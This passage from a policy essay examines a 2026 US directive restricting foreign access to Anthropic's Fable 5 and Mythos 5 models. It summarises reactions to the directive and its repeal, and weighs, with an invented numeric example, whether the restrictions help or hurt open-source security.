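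Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the evidence it had seen involved only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that argument, but as far as the public record shows, the government hasn't published evidence against it.

Security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, sent the government an open letter on 14 June. It had nearly 150 signatures by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind. They said defenders needed the best tools to repair old code before attackers reached it. Many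 of them run or work for companies that sell security products. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought their claims contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had evaluated the risks the models now presented. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had spent two weeks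 working with Anthropic to secure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

### Do restrictions on foreigners protect people at home?

In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village, a group that organises public tests of AI systems, makes the objection that matters most for shared code. It notes that many open-source developers aren't American citizens, so taking their tools away harms the software that Americans use. None of the five OpenSSL managers on the list described earlier is based in the United States, and Lasse Collin of XZ is Finnish. If they repair a flaw more slowly, it also stays longer in the copies Americans use.

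But attackers abroad lose a tool as well, so the result depends on whether defenders or attackers lose more. Suppose shared code contains 1,000 flaws that current models can find. In a year, American defenders repair 300 and foreign defenders another 300. Attackers find 10 per cent of the remaining 400, which gives them 40 flaws to use against anyone, including Americans. The table shows what a restriction might change.

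| Invented case | Foreign repairs | Flaws left | Share attackers find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 300 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Foreign defenders and attackers both lose a sixth | 250 | 450 | 8.3% | 38 |
| Foreign defenders lose half, attackers a sixth | 150 | 550 | 8.3% | 46 |
| Foreign defenders lose half, attackers nothing | 150 | 550 | 10% | 55 |

The figure of a one-sixth loss comes from the security firm mentioned earlier, which found that other leading models could detect five in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Americans end up marginally safer if both sides switch to a rival's model, but worse off if defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do.

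I'd expect defenders to find it harder.

Maintainers obey the law and their employers' rules, while criminals can use stolen accounts or download a Chinese model. Maintainers also need more help fixing bugs than finding them. Americans could still scan OpenSSL and send in the results, but a maintainer without access would get the reports and not the model, which Anthropic's partners now also use to write patches.

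The government's case is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at turning flaws into working attacks, and a Chinese state-backed group had already used an American model in break-ins. A country could reasonably keep that ability from strangers. But nationality is a poor test of who should have it, because it excludes a Swedish maintainer and admits an American criminal. Checking people's work and which code they maintain would exclude fewer of the people who repair that code.

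The June directive probably did little damage through shared code. Maintainers were releasing about 3.2 patches a day for flaws that Anthropic had reported, so even a complete halt for 18 days would have delayed only about 58 patches, and other models remained available. A lasting ban on all leading American models would do more damage, because foreign maintainers would fall further behind on code that American hospitals also run, and the hospitals could not quickly replace those maintainers.
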